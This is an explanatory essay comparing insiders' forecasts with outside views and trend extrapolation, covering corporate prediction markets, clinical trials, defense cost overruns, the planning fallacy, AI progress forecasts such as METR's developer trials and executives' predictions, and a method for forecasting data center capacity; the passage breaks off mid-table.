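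Traders in Ford's prediction market came from marketing, engineering and vehicle design. For 13 weeks in 2010 they forecast weekly sales of six models, as did Ford's official forecaster, who issued each forecast 11 days before the week began. The market's average squared error was 26% lower, so its typical miss was about 14% smaller. With only 78 forecasts, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. In a regression of sales on both forecasts, like the one for testing insiders against a trend, the market had a weight of 0.67 and the forecaster 0.38. Both weights were clearly above zero, so the official forecast added useful information to the market's. Ford kept the official forecast from most employees, so the traders and the forecaster probably knew somewhat different things, and an average of their forecasts might well have beaten either one.

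Google's markets on demand for its products, such as the number of Gmail users at the end of a quarter, were more accurate than the product managers' forecasts by a similar margin. The market organizers had asked each product manager to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, and they compared first-day market prices with those ranges. At Koch, markets on macroeconomic statistics reduced squared error by only 8 to 9% relative to the in-house experts.

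These results favor asking many employees over asking one expert. They don't show whether insiders beat outsiders, because at Ford and Google the employees and the experts were all insiders, and nobody at Koch has inside information on the American economy. The three companies ran some of the largest corporate prediction markets that Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of. Elsewhere the record of such markets is mixed, according to Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*.

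### Project deadlines and trial results

Google also ran markets on whether teams would finish projects on schedule, and traders were much too optimistic. Between 2005 and 2007, after allowing for other pricing errors, contracts that paid out if a project finished on time were priced about 24 percentage points above their eventual value. Prices showed no statistically significant optimism in the markets on demand and product quality, and leaned toward pessimism in those on news outside the company, so employees were most biased about the outcomes they had most control over.

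The people closest to a project made the bias worse. Team members and their friends accounted for about 10% of trades, were more likely than others to bet on the good outcome, and did not reliably profit from knowing the project. Programmers and staff at the Mountain View headquarters did better by betting against the optimists. They understood how Google built software, but most had no project of their own in the market. An experienced engineer from a neighboring team might therefore be a better source for a deadline forecast than a member of the team itself.

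Some of the traders may have been trying to impress their managers, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz found evidence that much of the optimism was sincere. When Google's share price rose by 2%, a fairly ordinary daily move, the prices of contracts on good outcomes rose by 3 to 4 percentage points, and the effect was gone two days later. A good mood explains this better than a wish to impress managers does. New employees were especially optimistic, perhaps because they treated deadlines as forecasts, although Google advised setting goals that teams would meet 65% of the time. The bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the period, as traders gained experience and the worst ones stopped trading. Traders were also not always optimistic. One executive told a company meeting that they had bet heavily against Google making an executive hire, which it failed to make for six quarters in a row, and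 joked about the "lack of brown-nosing".

Clinical trials allow a larger test, because investigators must register a planned completion date and number of patients in advance. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials between 2013 and 2017, and 740 replied. They gave the probabilities that their trial would have a statistically significant result in favor of the treatment, recruit all its planned patients, and close by the registered date. Some of these forecasts ran longer than two years.

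The table compares the investigators' Brier scores with those of a base rate calculated from other trials. The last column gives the AUC (area under the curve), a measure of discrimination. If one picks at random a trial in which the event happened and one in which it didn't, the AUC is the chance that the first trial's investigator gave the higher probability. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Event | Trials scored | Average forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' Brier score | Base rate's Brier score | AUC |
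|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Closed on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The rows differ in ways that the average error does not show. Subtracting the average overestimate from every forecast lowers the Brier score by the square of that overestimate. For on-time closure, this is 0.588 squared, or 0.35, which leaves a score of about 0.17 (slightly less if negative probabilities count as zero). Giving every trial the true frequency of on-time closure, 13.4%, would still have scored better, at 0.12. For recruitment, the corrected forecasts score about the same as the true frequency. For the scientific result, they score 0.22, against 0.25 for the true frequency. That gap is small and the sample is only 104 trials, but together with the AUC it suggests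 that the investigators knew something about whether their treatment would work, though they knew almost nothing about their timetables that distinguished one trial from another.

The study has weaknesses that probably make the investigators look like worse forecasters than they are. Benjamin and colleagues paid nothing for accuracy, designed the survey to take under five minutes, and got answers that were nearly all multiples of five. The scoring was also strict, counting a trial as a failure if it enrolled 98 of 100 planned patients or closed a week late. Some investigators may have been answering a looser question, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13% and 72%. Over-optimistic recruitment is a familiar problem in medicine. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* quotes "Muench's Third Law", a joking rule that trial planners should divide the promised number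 of patients by at least ten.

In an earlier study cited by Benjamin and colleagues, neurologists forecast the results of treatment trials. Co-investigators in the trials were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. Optimism about a drug may therefore be common across a field, in which case replacing an insider with an independent expert in that field wouldn't remove it.

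### The final cost of defense contracts

American defense contractors must tell the government every month how much they have spent, how much work they have finished and what they expect the whole contract to cost. Anyone with the first two figures can calculate a separate estimate of the total cost. *Value Cost Management Report to Evaluate the Contractor's Estimate at Completion* (Christensen, 1999) uses the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft as an example.

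By April 1990, the contractors had finished work with a budget of $1,491 million and had spent $1,950 million on it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a cost index of 0.765, which means they were getting about 76 cents' worth of planned work for every dollar. The total budget was $4,046 million. If the rest of the work went at the same rate, the final cost would be

spent so far + (total budget − budget for finished work) ÷ cost index
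= 1,950 + (4,046 − 1,491) ÷ 0.765
≈ $5,290 million

The contractors estimated a final cost of $4,400 million. To meet that estimate, they would have had to do the remaining $2,555 million of planned work for $2,450 million, or $1.04 of work per dollar. The project was 37% complete and had shown no sign of such an improvement. It was also behind schedule, having finished 72% of the work due by then. A more pessimistic formula, which multiplies the cost index by this schedule index, gives a final cost of $6,612 million.

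Nobody knows which estimate was closest to the A-12's final cost, because Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled the program in January 1991. The evidence that the formulas do better comes from completed contracts. *Cost overrun optimism* (Christensen, 1994) analyzed 64 of them and found that both contractors and government staff projected overruns that were too small throughout the contracts' lives. *An analysis of cost overruns on defense acquisition contracts* (Christensen, 1993) tested an observation by Pentagon officials, who had reviewed 500 contracts and found that a contract already over budget when 15% complete was unlikely to recover.

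The formulas are also too optimistic, though less so. Christensen and Rees (2002) found in *Is the CPI-Based EAC a Lower Bound to the Final Cost* that the estimate from the cost index was a reasonable minimum for the final cost. Christensen (2004) tested whether the more pessimistic formula gave a maximum in *Is the Cumulative SCI-Based EAC an Upper Bound to the Final Cost*, and found that on average its estimate was also a minimum.

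Contractors may have become more realistic after the A-12. *EAC Evaluation Methods* (Christensen and Templin, 2002) examined 240 contracts. On those that finished by the end of 1991, the average overrun grew from 1.7% of the value of finished work at the 20% completion point to 6.5% at the end. On those that started later, it grew from 2.6% to 4.4%, which was not a statistically significant change. However, the 41 contracts that started before the end of 1991 and finished after it had an average overrun that rose from 2.0% to 13.9%. The later group also excludes contracts that were still far from finished when the study ended, and slow contracts are often the troubled ones. Within the later group, overruns on development contracts still grew significantly, from 0.9% to 5.8%, while those on production contracts did not, seemingly because designing something new leaves more room for late surprises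 than building another copy.

The formula in these studies uses the contractors' own unpublished figures rather than a published trend, and leaves out only their opinion of what happens next. The contractors had excellent inside information but made poor forecasts from it. An outsider who could get the monthly figures would often have done better by extrapolating them than by asking for a prediction. In *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, Abba (2026) recalls that Abba's Pentagon office routinely gave senior officials this kind of independent estimate for large contracts, but was denied its usual oversight of the highly classified A-12.

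### Why people underestimate their own projects

Benjamin and colleagues attribute the investigators' poor timetables to the *planning fallacy*, a term that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. It is a form of optimism bias in which people believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have not.

The standard demonstration comes from Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994). They asked 37 psychology students to predict when they would finish their final-year theses:

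| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Best prediction | 33.9 |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

About 30% of the students finished their theses by the date they had predicted. On average, the theses took a week longer than the students' worst-case estimates, so also asking insiders for a pessimistic estimate may not correct their optimism.

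The same paper gives some evidence about the cause. When students thought aloud while predicting, they mostly described how they would do the work and seldom mentioned how long earlier assignments had taken. Those who remembered a late assignment tended to blame something unusual, such as a broken computer, which gave them a reason to ignore it. The bias disappeared when the researchers made students recall past assignments and connect them with the current one. People also didn't underestimate how long others would take. Insiders normally have the most detailed plan, which lists the steps to the finish but usually leaves out problems nobody has thought of yet.

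Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) call forecasting from the plan the *inside view*, and forecasting from the record of similar projects the *outside view*. Their example is a team in Israel, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision-making. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert rated their own team slightly below average, and it eventually finished after eight years.

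The expert had known all this a few minutes earlier but had still written down a figure in the same range as everyone else's. Insiders can take the outside view, and an insider may be the only person present who knows the record of similar projects. An outsider who adds up the months in a company's construction schedule is taking the inside view with less information than an insider has.

### Forecasting from a reference class

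*Reference class forecasting* is a procedure for taking the outside view. Lovallo and Kahneman's 2003 version has five steps. Suppose an investigator expects a trial to take 24 months (all figures here are invented).

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, such as trials of comparable size in the same disease. The class has to include trials that were late, abandoned or still running.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes. Say the median trial took 1.4 times as long as planned, which would mean 33.6 months here.
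3. Ask the investigator where this trial belongs in the distribution. Experienced hospitals are taking part, so the investigator places it among the faster ones, at 1.15 times the plan, or 27.6 months.
4. Estimate how well such judgments have predicted outcomes before, as a correlation between 0 and 1.
5. Move from the median toward the investigator's figure by that fraction. With a correlation of 0.3, the forecast is 33.6 − 0.3 × 6, or 31.8 months. (This simple version assumes that investigators' guesses vary about as much as real outcomes do.)

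The fourth step is to decide how much weight to give inside knowledge. Benjamin and colleagues' AUC of 0.55 for on-time closure corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06, assuming forecasts follow a bell curve. With that correlation, the investigator's opinion would shorten the forecast by about 11 days. For the scientific result, an AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, which is high enough to make the investigator's opinion worth using.

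Governments mostly use a shorter version that skips the insider's judgment. Under guidance that Bent Flyvbjerg prepared for Britain's transport ministry in 2004, planners of a rail project add 40% to its estimated cost if they can accept an even chance of overrunning, and 57% if they can accept only a one-in-five chance. The added percentage corrects for both sincere optimism and deliberate understatement, which Flyvbjerg blames for many overruns.

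The usual objection to outside forecasts is that the choice of reference class largely determines the result. Among Christensen and Templin's contracts from before the A-12's cancellation, the average final overrun was 4.7% for the Air Force, 5.5% for the Navy and 9.8% for the Army. A contractor who wanted a low estimate could find a reason to use the Air Force contracts. Narrowing the class makes it more relevant but leaves fewer cases, and the narrowest class contains only the project being forecast.

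Even a carefully chosen reference class can give a misleading base rate. Benjamin and colleagues calculated that 27.3% of comparable trials closed on time, about twice the 13.4% they observed among their respondents' trials. The base rate was probably too high because it counted only trials with a recorded completion date, while their own sample included trials that were still open after the planned date.

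In the same case, however, choosing a poor reference class did much less harm than relying on the inside view. The unsuitable base rate had a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for the ideal one. The investigators, who forecast however they liked, scored 0.52, about 0.4 worse than the ideal. People who forecast from a plan are also making a choice about past projects, because they give them no weight. Forecasters can limit their freedom to pick a convenient class by fixing it before they calculate its average and by trying two or three classes to see how far the answers differ.

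That reply is strong when every plausible class gives a similar answer, as with clinical trials, nearly all of which run late. It is weaker for an unusual project. In April 1990 the A-12 project had spent 31% more than planned on the work it had finished, so the average overrun of any of those classes would have been a very poor forecast, and the project's own progress was much better evidence. In such a case it makes more sense to base the outside view on projects that had got equally far and were in similar trouble. The Pentagon's rule about contracts that are 15% complete does roughly this.

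### What the insiders controlled and what they could see

One possible explanation for all these results is that insiders are better than outsiders at forecasting what their organization controls or already observes, and worse at forecasting outside conditions and their own completion dates.

Hutton and colleagues' results fit the idea well, but the idea came from those results, so they can't count as a test of it. The downturn study fits only if we separate forecasting the economy from forecasting its effect on one company. Altig and colleagues' executives and the plant managers fit the part about observation, because they can see orders coming in and no historical series contains next month's orders. But they don't control their customers, so control explains little in these cases.

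Insiders' control over outcomes explains the other studies' results less well. Google's employees had the most control over their own projects, and optimism was strongest in the markets on those projects. Investigators have more influence over recruitment and timetables than over whether a drug works, yet they were better at predicting which drugs would succeed. Defense contractors controlled the work and saw its cost every month, but formulas still predicted the final cost more accurately. The explanation fits these cases only if its exception for completion dates is extended to final costs and patient numbers.

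The claim about outside conditions is also only partly right. Koch's traders forecast almost only outside events, from unemployment to the price of spandex in China, and their prices were well calibrated with almost no bias. They weren't compared with professional economists, so this doesn't show that they were as accurate. But it suggests that insiders are weak on outside events because they lack special information, which an outside forecast can supply. On their own projects, insiders often have the information but use it poorly.

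A better-supported explanation would leave out control. Insiders know more about what they can already see, but they are too optimistic about how their own unfinished plans will turn out. Their knowledge has the larger effect when they forecast a factory's sales for next year, for example, while their optimism has by far the larger effect when they forecast a trial's closing date.

Differences in feedback may explain the pattern instead. Factory managers see their sales figures every year and can learn from their mistakes, whereas an investigator may run only a handful of trials in a career. At Google, where traders settled their bets every quarter, the optimism faded within about two years. If feedback is what matters, insiders could also learn to forecast deadlines, provided someone tracked their accuracy. Defense contractors don't fit this explanation well, because they kept underestimating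 despite having decades of completed contracts to learn from. But a higher estimate could also have lost them the program's funding.

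## The record of insiders and experts on AI progress

Most respondents to surveys of AI experts are professors, policy researchers or engineers without access to the leading laboratories' unpublished work, so the results show little about insiders. There is less evidence on people closer to the work. It includes one experiment in which programmers forecast their own tasks, and a few dated remarks and projections from laboratory leaders.

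### Programmers who forecast their own tasks

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers how much AI would speed up their own work and then timed them. The programmers had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, so they were insiders on their projects, but not on the AI tools. Before the trial, only 44% had used Cursor, the code editor most of them worked with during it.

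Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. In total, the programmers worked through 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each, and earned $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported their times. Because the forecasts came before the coin flip, the researchers could use them to adjust for differences in difficulty between the two groups of tasks. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

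| | Change in completion time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The programmers expected tasks to take 0.76 times as long with AI, but the tasks took 1.19 times as long, so the forecast was off by a factor of 1.57. The machine learning experts were off by a factor of 1.92, even though Becker and colleagues offered them money for accuracy and offered the programmers none. People closer to the work did better, but someone who assumed that AI would make no difference would have been off by a factor of only 1.19. A base rate from published research would not have helped much, because two earlier experiments with artificial coding tasks had found speedups of 21% and 56%.

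Some of the machine learning experts worked at leading AI laboratories. Becker and colleagues combined their answers with those of academics, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether laboratory staff did better.

The programmers' forecasts contained useful information despite their large average error. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. The programmers could also tell where AI would be most useful. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew steadily as the forecast savings shrank.

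Their estimate fell only from 24% to 20% after they did the work. A likely reason is that a programmer who finishes a task in two hours with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it.

The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. It tested early-2025 AI tools on large, mature codebases that the programmers knew very well, where AI had the least to offer. The trial is therefore much better evidence about forecasters' accuracy than about how much AI can help programmers now.

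### Why METR's newer estimates are probably too low

METR, which ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning programmers, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. It reported a 4% cut for the new recruits, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

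METR thinks both figures probably understate the true speedup, because the experiment missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

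Suppose a programmer has nine 2-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and one 20-hour task that AI reduces to 2 hours (the figures are invented). AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the programmer leaves the long task out of the experiment, the results will show no time saved.

This argument works only if programmers are right about which tasks AI helps with, as they were in the first trial. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found the same in the newer data, where AI saved 12% of the time on tasks for which programmers had forecast a substantial saving, against 6% across the whole sample. The missing tasks would therefore probably have raised the estimate, though nobody knows by how much. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found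 it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

In late 2025, a programmer who repeated the old forecast of a 24% saving could well have been right. When the technology improves this quickly, a badly wrong forecast can become roughly correct within a year, even if the forecaster has learned nothing.

In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. METR wants to ask the same people the same questions again, which would let it compare their forecasts with their later reports, but not with a measured outcome.

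### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months and might write essentially all of it in twelve. Whether the 90% forecast came true depends on whose code Amodei meant and what counts as code.

| Possible meaning | Share written by AI |
|---|---|
| Code merged into Anthropic's codebase | About 50% in October 2025, more than 80% in May 2026 |
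| Code merged by certain Anthropic teams | About 90% in October 2025 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025 |
| Code across the software industry | Far below 90% in September 2025 |

The October figures are estimates from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety group that drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. The May figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The assessment of the industry comes from ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*.

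Merged code at Anthropic is probably the fairest measure, because choosing Anthropic favors the forecast and merged code is what people usually mean by code written. By that measure the forecast was wrong. Fourteen months after Amodei spoke, the company still put the share at "more than 80%". Yet in October 2025 Amodei had said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, adding only when questioned that this applied to many teams and "not uniformly".

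Amodei's forecast was much more accurate about direction than timing. Anthropic revealed in 2026 that Claude's share of merged code had been in the low single digits before February 2025. If that share was 3%, a forecast of no change would have been 47 percentage points too low in October, while Amodei's was 40 points too high. The average of the two would have been 46.5%, close to Redwood Research's estimate. One case proves little, but here averaging in an insider's far too optimistic forecast would have improved on the no-change forecast. Outsiders could not have made this correction in March 2025 because they had no published series to start from.

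Redwood Research also tried to score the forecast as a probability. If Amodei's median was 4.5 months, the middle of the stated range, the forecast implies roughly a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months and a 35% chance of missing. Redwood Research's writer had expected a miss and claimed "a little over 1 bit" of credit, a small win over Amodei. A bit is a factor of two in the probability given to what happened, so the writer would have put the chance of a miss at somewhat more than 70%.

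Remarks by individual engineers were even less representative. In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, had written no code by hand for more than two months. That was presumably true, but even in May people at Anthropic still wrote some of the company's code by hand.

Daring Fireball's blog post *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast a year later, expecting it to look laughable, but concluded that AI might by then be writing 90% or more of all new lines of code. Six months earlier, ITPro had called the same forecast nowhere near reality. Some of the difference reflects real progress, but neither verdict used an agreed measure of AI's share of new code.

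### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met the goal "according to our measurements".

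OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As evidence, its announcement reports that in mid-August, AI agents in the research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. But agents still needed help, even on tasks much shorter than a few days. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes involved at least one human intervention.

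The claim is still believable. Anthropic reports that METR had already found Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring, capable of software tasks of at least 16 hours, or two working days. Interns also need supervision, so frequent interventions don't contradict the definition. But OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and announced the result. An outside judge with a definition from October 2025 might have agreed with OpenAI, or might have required the system to finish most multi-day tasks unaided.

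It is also unclear how much inside knowledge the goal reflected. According to Anthropic's account of METR's measurements, the best Claude model in March 2025 could do tasks of about an hour and a half. That length would reach about 9 hours by September 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and about 34 hours if it doubled every four months. A forecaster with only the published chart would therefore have expected systems that could do one to four days' work, which is about what Altman called plausible.

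### Revenue projections against revenue

Revenue is a cleaner test because companies have to account for it. OpenAI's revenue has closely followed its trend. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) extrapolated growth of 3.2-fold a year and expected annualized revenue above $20 billion by December. OpenAI later reported more than $20 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. At the same growth rate, $13 billion in August 2025 would become $41.6 billion in August 2026, and You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the outcome at "over $40 billion".

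OpenAI's own projection implied slower growth. In the third quarter of 2025, the company projected revenue of $100 billion in 2028, according to a report in The Information cited in Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*. Reaching that from about $13 billion in 2025 would require revenue to roughly double every year, but it tripled over the next twelve months. The projection could still turn out right if growth slows later. However, a forecast of steady growth toward $100 billion would have been less accurate for the first year than the trend. A base rate from other companies would have been even less accurate, since Epoch AI could find no company that had grown from around $10 billion to $100 billion so quickly.

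Altman sounded more ambitious in public. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* (Ma, 2025) describes an interview around the start of November in which he hinted at $100 billion by 2027, a year earlier than the projection. Different definitions could explain some of the gap, because annualized revenue passes $100 billion well before a full year's revenue does. The public hint was closer to the trend, which reaches $100 billion in annualized revenue in about May 2027. Statements made for effect are not always less accurate than internal ones, though it would be rash to rely on that.

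Anthropic's revenue growth sped up in 2026. Revenue had grown ninefold in 2025, from $1 billion to $9 billion annualized, and at that pace it would have reached $32 billion by the end of July 2026. You and Bye report $65 billion, twice as much. They suggest that coding agents reached a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's engineers had used that model before customers did, so they might have foreseen the faster growth. An internal projection from December 2025 would show whether they did.

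The two companies' revenue levels aren't directly comparable because, when customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole price and OpenAI counts only its own share. This matters less when comparing each company with its own past, unless the proportion of its sales made through cloud providers changes a lot.

### Why public statements make weak evidence

Amodei and Altman presumably knew more about their companies than almost anyone, and both had reasons to sound confident. But even sincere public statements are a poor basis for measuring forecasting skill.

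One problem is selection. Suppose a company's managers have twenty goals for the year and reach ten. If they announce only five that they are already confident about, the public record could show five successes and no failures. Journalists also select, and they may favor the boldest predictions, which are more likely to fail. Nobody knows how these effects balance out, so we can't estimate leaders' accuracy by counting their hits and misses.

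The vague wording adds to the problem, because "plausible" could mean a 20% chance or an 80% chance, and "may be in a world where" is compatible with any outcome. Survey organizers can avoid these problems by fixing each question, its date and the source that will settle it beforehand, and by asking everyone for a probability. They then have to score every question, including the dull ones and those whose answers embarrass the forecaster.

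Public statements are still useful when they are specific. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish more predictions about the next 3 to 12 months with clear criteria, and worried that criticizing Amodei would discourage this. The worry is reasonable, because an executive who gives a number and a date is easier to prove wrong than one who says progress will be rapid, and ought to get some credit for being specific.

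### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, put 172 fixed questions to 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 questions to resolve. The institute grouped participants by expertise rather than by access to unpublished work, so the results don't show how insiders in particular performed.

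Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

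| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On a typical question, the experts gave the outcome 2.8 times the probability that the superforecasters did, a lead of about 1.5 bits. Expertise seems to have helped on the AI questions, even though it made no difference overall. However, all four results reflect the same surge in language models, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

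The experts who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about technologies meant to slow climate change, so general caution alone doesn't explain their AI errors. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Adjusting all their technology forecasts for excess optimism would have improved the climate forecasts but made the AI forecasts worse.

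The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but no evidence that it beat the trend formula. These results cover all 38 questions together, and many of those concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Both formulas suit such questions, so the results don't show that extrapolation was the better method for AI.

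### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public about AI every month since June 2025. When the institute introduced the panel, it listed 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. Twenty of the people from industry, or about 6% of all the experts, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

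The institute found no systematic differences between the four groups' forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The institute concluded that this raises questions about the popular belief that employees of AI companies expect faster progress than others do. But the industry group is a poor test of that belief, because three-quarters of its members didn't work at the five leading companies. Even if all 20 employees of those companies had given higher answers than everyone else in the group, the group's median would have been only at about the 69th percentile of the other 56 members' answers.

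Similar forecasts can still differ in accuracy on individual questions. The institute planned to compare the groups' accuracy as questions resolved, but it does not seem to have published that comparison yet. The result will describe people in industry generally unless the institute scores the 20 separately.

Some of the panel's forecasts have already proved too low. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure of 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the score meant 5 problems solved out of 15, so it is a rough measure.

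The same thing happened with METR's time horizons in the spring of 2026. LEAP asked for the longest software task that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That result came 18 days after the survey opened, and it exceeded the public's year-end forecast and nearly matched the experts'.

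The experts' median looks much like an extrapolation of an old trend. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as METR's 50% measure did from 2019 to 2025, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April grows to 3.4 hours by the end of December. If it doubles every four months, which Anthropic describes as the more recent pace, it grows to 6.4 hours. So the choice of trend mattered more than the choice between experts and superforecasters. The same panel's median expert expected an AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2030. Starting from Mythos Preview's result, even the slower doubling would reach that level by about February 2027.

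A few insiders could have helped a great deal here. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview by March, when the company polled them about it, and would have had a fair idea that the next published score would be much higher. But if any of them were on the panel, their answers would have had little effect on a median of several hundred responses.

### What a fair test would need

Testing whether laboratory insiders forecast more accurately than a trend extrapolation would require asking them privately about their own company before the outcomes are known. Superforecasters and outside experts should answer the same fixed questions on the same day. The organizers would also set the trend baseline that day, publish every score afterward, and regress the outcomes on both the trend and the insiders' answers.

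None of the work above does all of this. METR's trial had fixed questions, insiders and a measured outcome, but it concerned programmers' own tasks rather than a laboratory's progress. The revenue projections concern the right companies but are too few, and companies prepare such figures partly for investors. The tournament compared its forecasters with a trend but did not separate insiders from other experts.

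LEAP could come closest with fairly small changes, since it already puts the same questions to laboratory staff and superforecasters. It would need to include more laboratory staff, because 20 people at five companies is an average of four per company, and to score them separately on questions about their employers.

It would also need plenty of questions. Suppose the insiders' average advantage over the trend is a quarter as large as the typical variation in that advantage from one question to the next. The average would stand two standard errors above zero after

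(2 ÷ 0.25)² = 64 independent questions.

If the questions overlap so much that forty provide only as much information as ten independent ones, the test needs 256 questions. With ten questions per company each quarter, five companies would supply that many in a little over a year.

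## Turning developers' reported plans into a deployment forecast

Forecasters of power plants and data centers have far more insider reports to work with than forecasters of AI progress do. Developers tell energy agencies and grid operators what they are building and when they expect to finish, and a year or two later anyone can check whether they did. These reports are plans rather than forecasts, but a forecaster can correct their total using how earlier reports turned out. This is a kind of reference class forecasting.

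### From a list of projects to a forecast

Suppose someone wants to forecast how much data center capacity will open in one region by the end of next year (the figures in this example are invented).

1. List every project due by then, with its size, reported opening date and customer. The projects add up to 10 GW.
2. Remove duplicates. Two utilities have each listed a 2 GW campus for the same customer, who will build only one of them. That leaves 8 GW.
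3. Sort the projects by stage, because a site that is already testing its equipment is much more likely to open than one without a permit.
4. For each stage, find the *realization rate*, which is the share of past plans that developers completed by the reported date.
5. Use the record of past delays to estimate what further share will open late but before the deadline. A site due at the end of September still counts if it is up to three months late, while a site due on December 31 has no such margin.
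6. Multiply each stage's capacity by the two shares combined, and add up the results.

| Stage | Reported plans (GW) | Open by the reported date | Late, but open by the deadline | Forecast (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1.0 | 80% | 18% | 0.98 |
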